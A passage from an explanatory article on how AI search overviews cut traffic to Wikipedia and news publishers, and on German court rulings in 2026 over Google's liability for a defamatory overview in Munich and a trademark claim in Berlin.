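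Evidence from Wikipedia points in the same direction. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, where overviews were presumably less common. They estimated that overviews reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15 percent, as Xu and colleagues report. Agarwal and Sen point out that this method can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. For example, English speakers may have taken up chatbots sooner.

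Publishers' losses are harder to attribute. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. Google didn't open AI Overviews to all US users until about two years into that period, so they can't explain the whole decline. The music site Stereogum blames AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue.

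Answer engines depend on these websites. Retrieval can supply a new fact only if somebody has published it, and a model's training data won't cover yesterday's council meeting. At least 50.6 percent of the pages cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carried advertising, which earns money only when people visit. If publishers produce less, engines will have to rely more on social media posts, company websites and machine-written pages. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but it needs readers because some of them become editors and donors.

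Xu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poorer sources lead to less faithful answers, which then weaken the incentive to publish good work. Their data give only limited support to the link between poor sources and unfaithful answers, since they found that the credibility of sources and how well claims were supported were largely independent. Poorer sources are more likely to make answers less correct than less faithful, because an engine can summarize a poor page faithfully. This damage would appear slowly, and none of these studies has measured it.

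### Who answers for errors

Users' habit of not checking answers became a legal question in Munich. When someone entered the name of a local publishing house, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices and subscription traps. It mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

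Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it should be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. It said that the links showed users that the information came from others, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly and could check the sources. It also pointed to real complaints from the publisher's customers and said that the disputed text no longer appeared.

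The Munich regional court mostly rejected this defence on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text contained advice, a newly worded evaluation of the results, and connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. German law does not require search engines to check every page, because the web would be unusable without search engines, but the court found that people can manage without overviews and that Google could compare an overview with its sources. If Google were not liable, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false connection.

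The judges compared people who read only an overview with people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense alone, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The order forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court refused to limit the order to Germany (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

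A Berlin court reached a different result four days later, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). A perfume maker had sued because overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own commercial communication. Users would recognize the text as a search format, and each statement had a link to a matching result. Trademark law and the law on false accusations cover different issues, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. Both suggest that an engine faces less legal risk when its answers stay close to their sources.

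The Munich decision is a preliminary injunction from a lower court, and Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, Tech Times reported. Google told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web. That description doesn't fit the Munich overview, whose central claim appeared on none of the linked pages. Neither ruling settles whether Google would be liable for an overview that did reflect the web by accurately copying a false accusation from a website.
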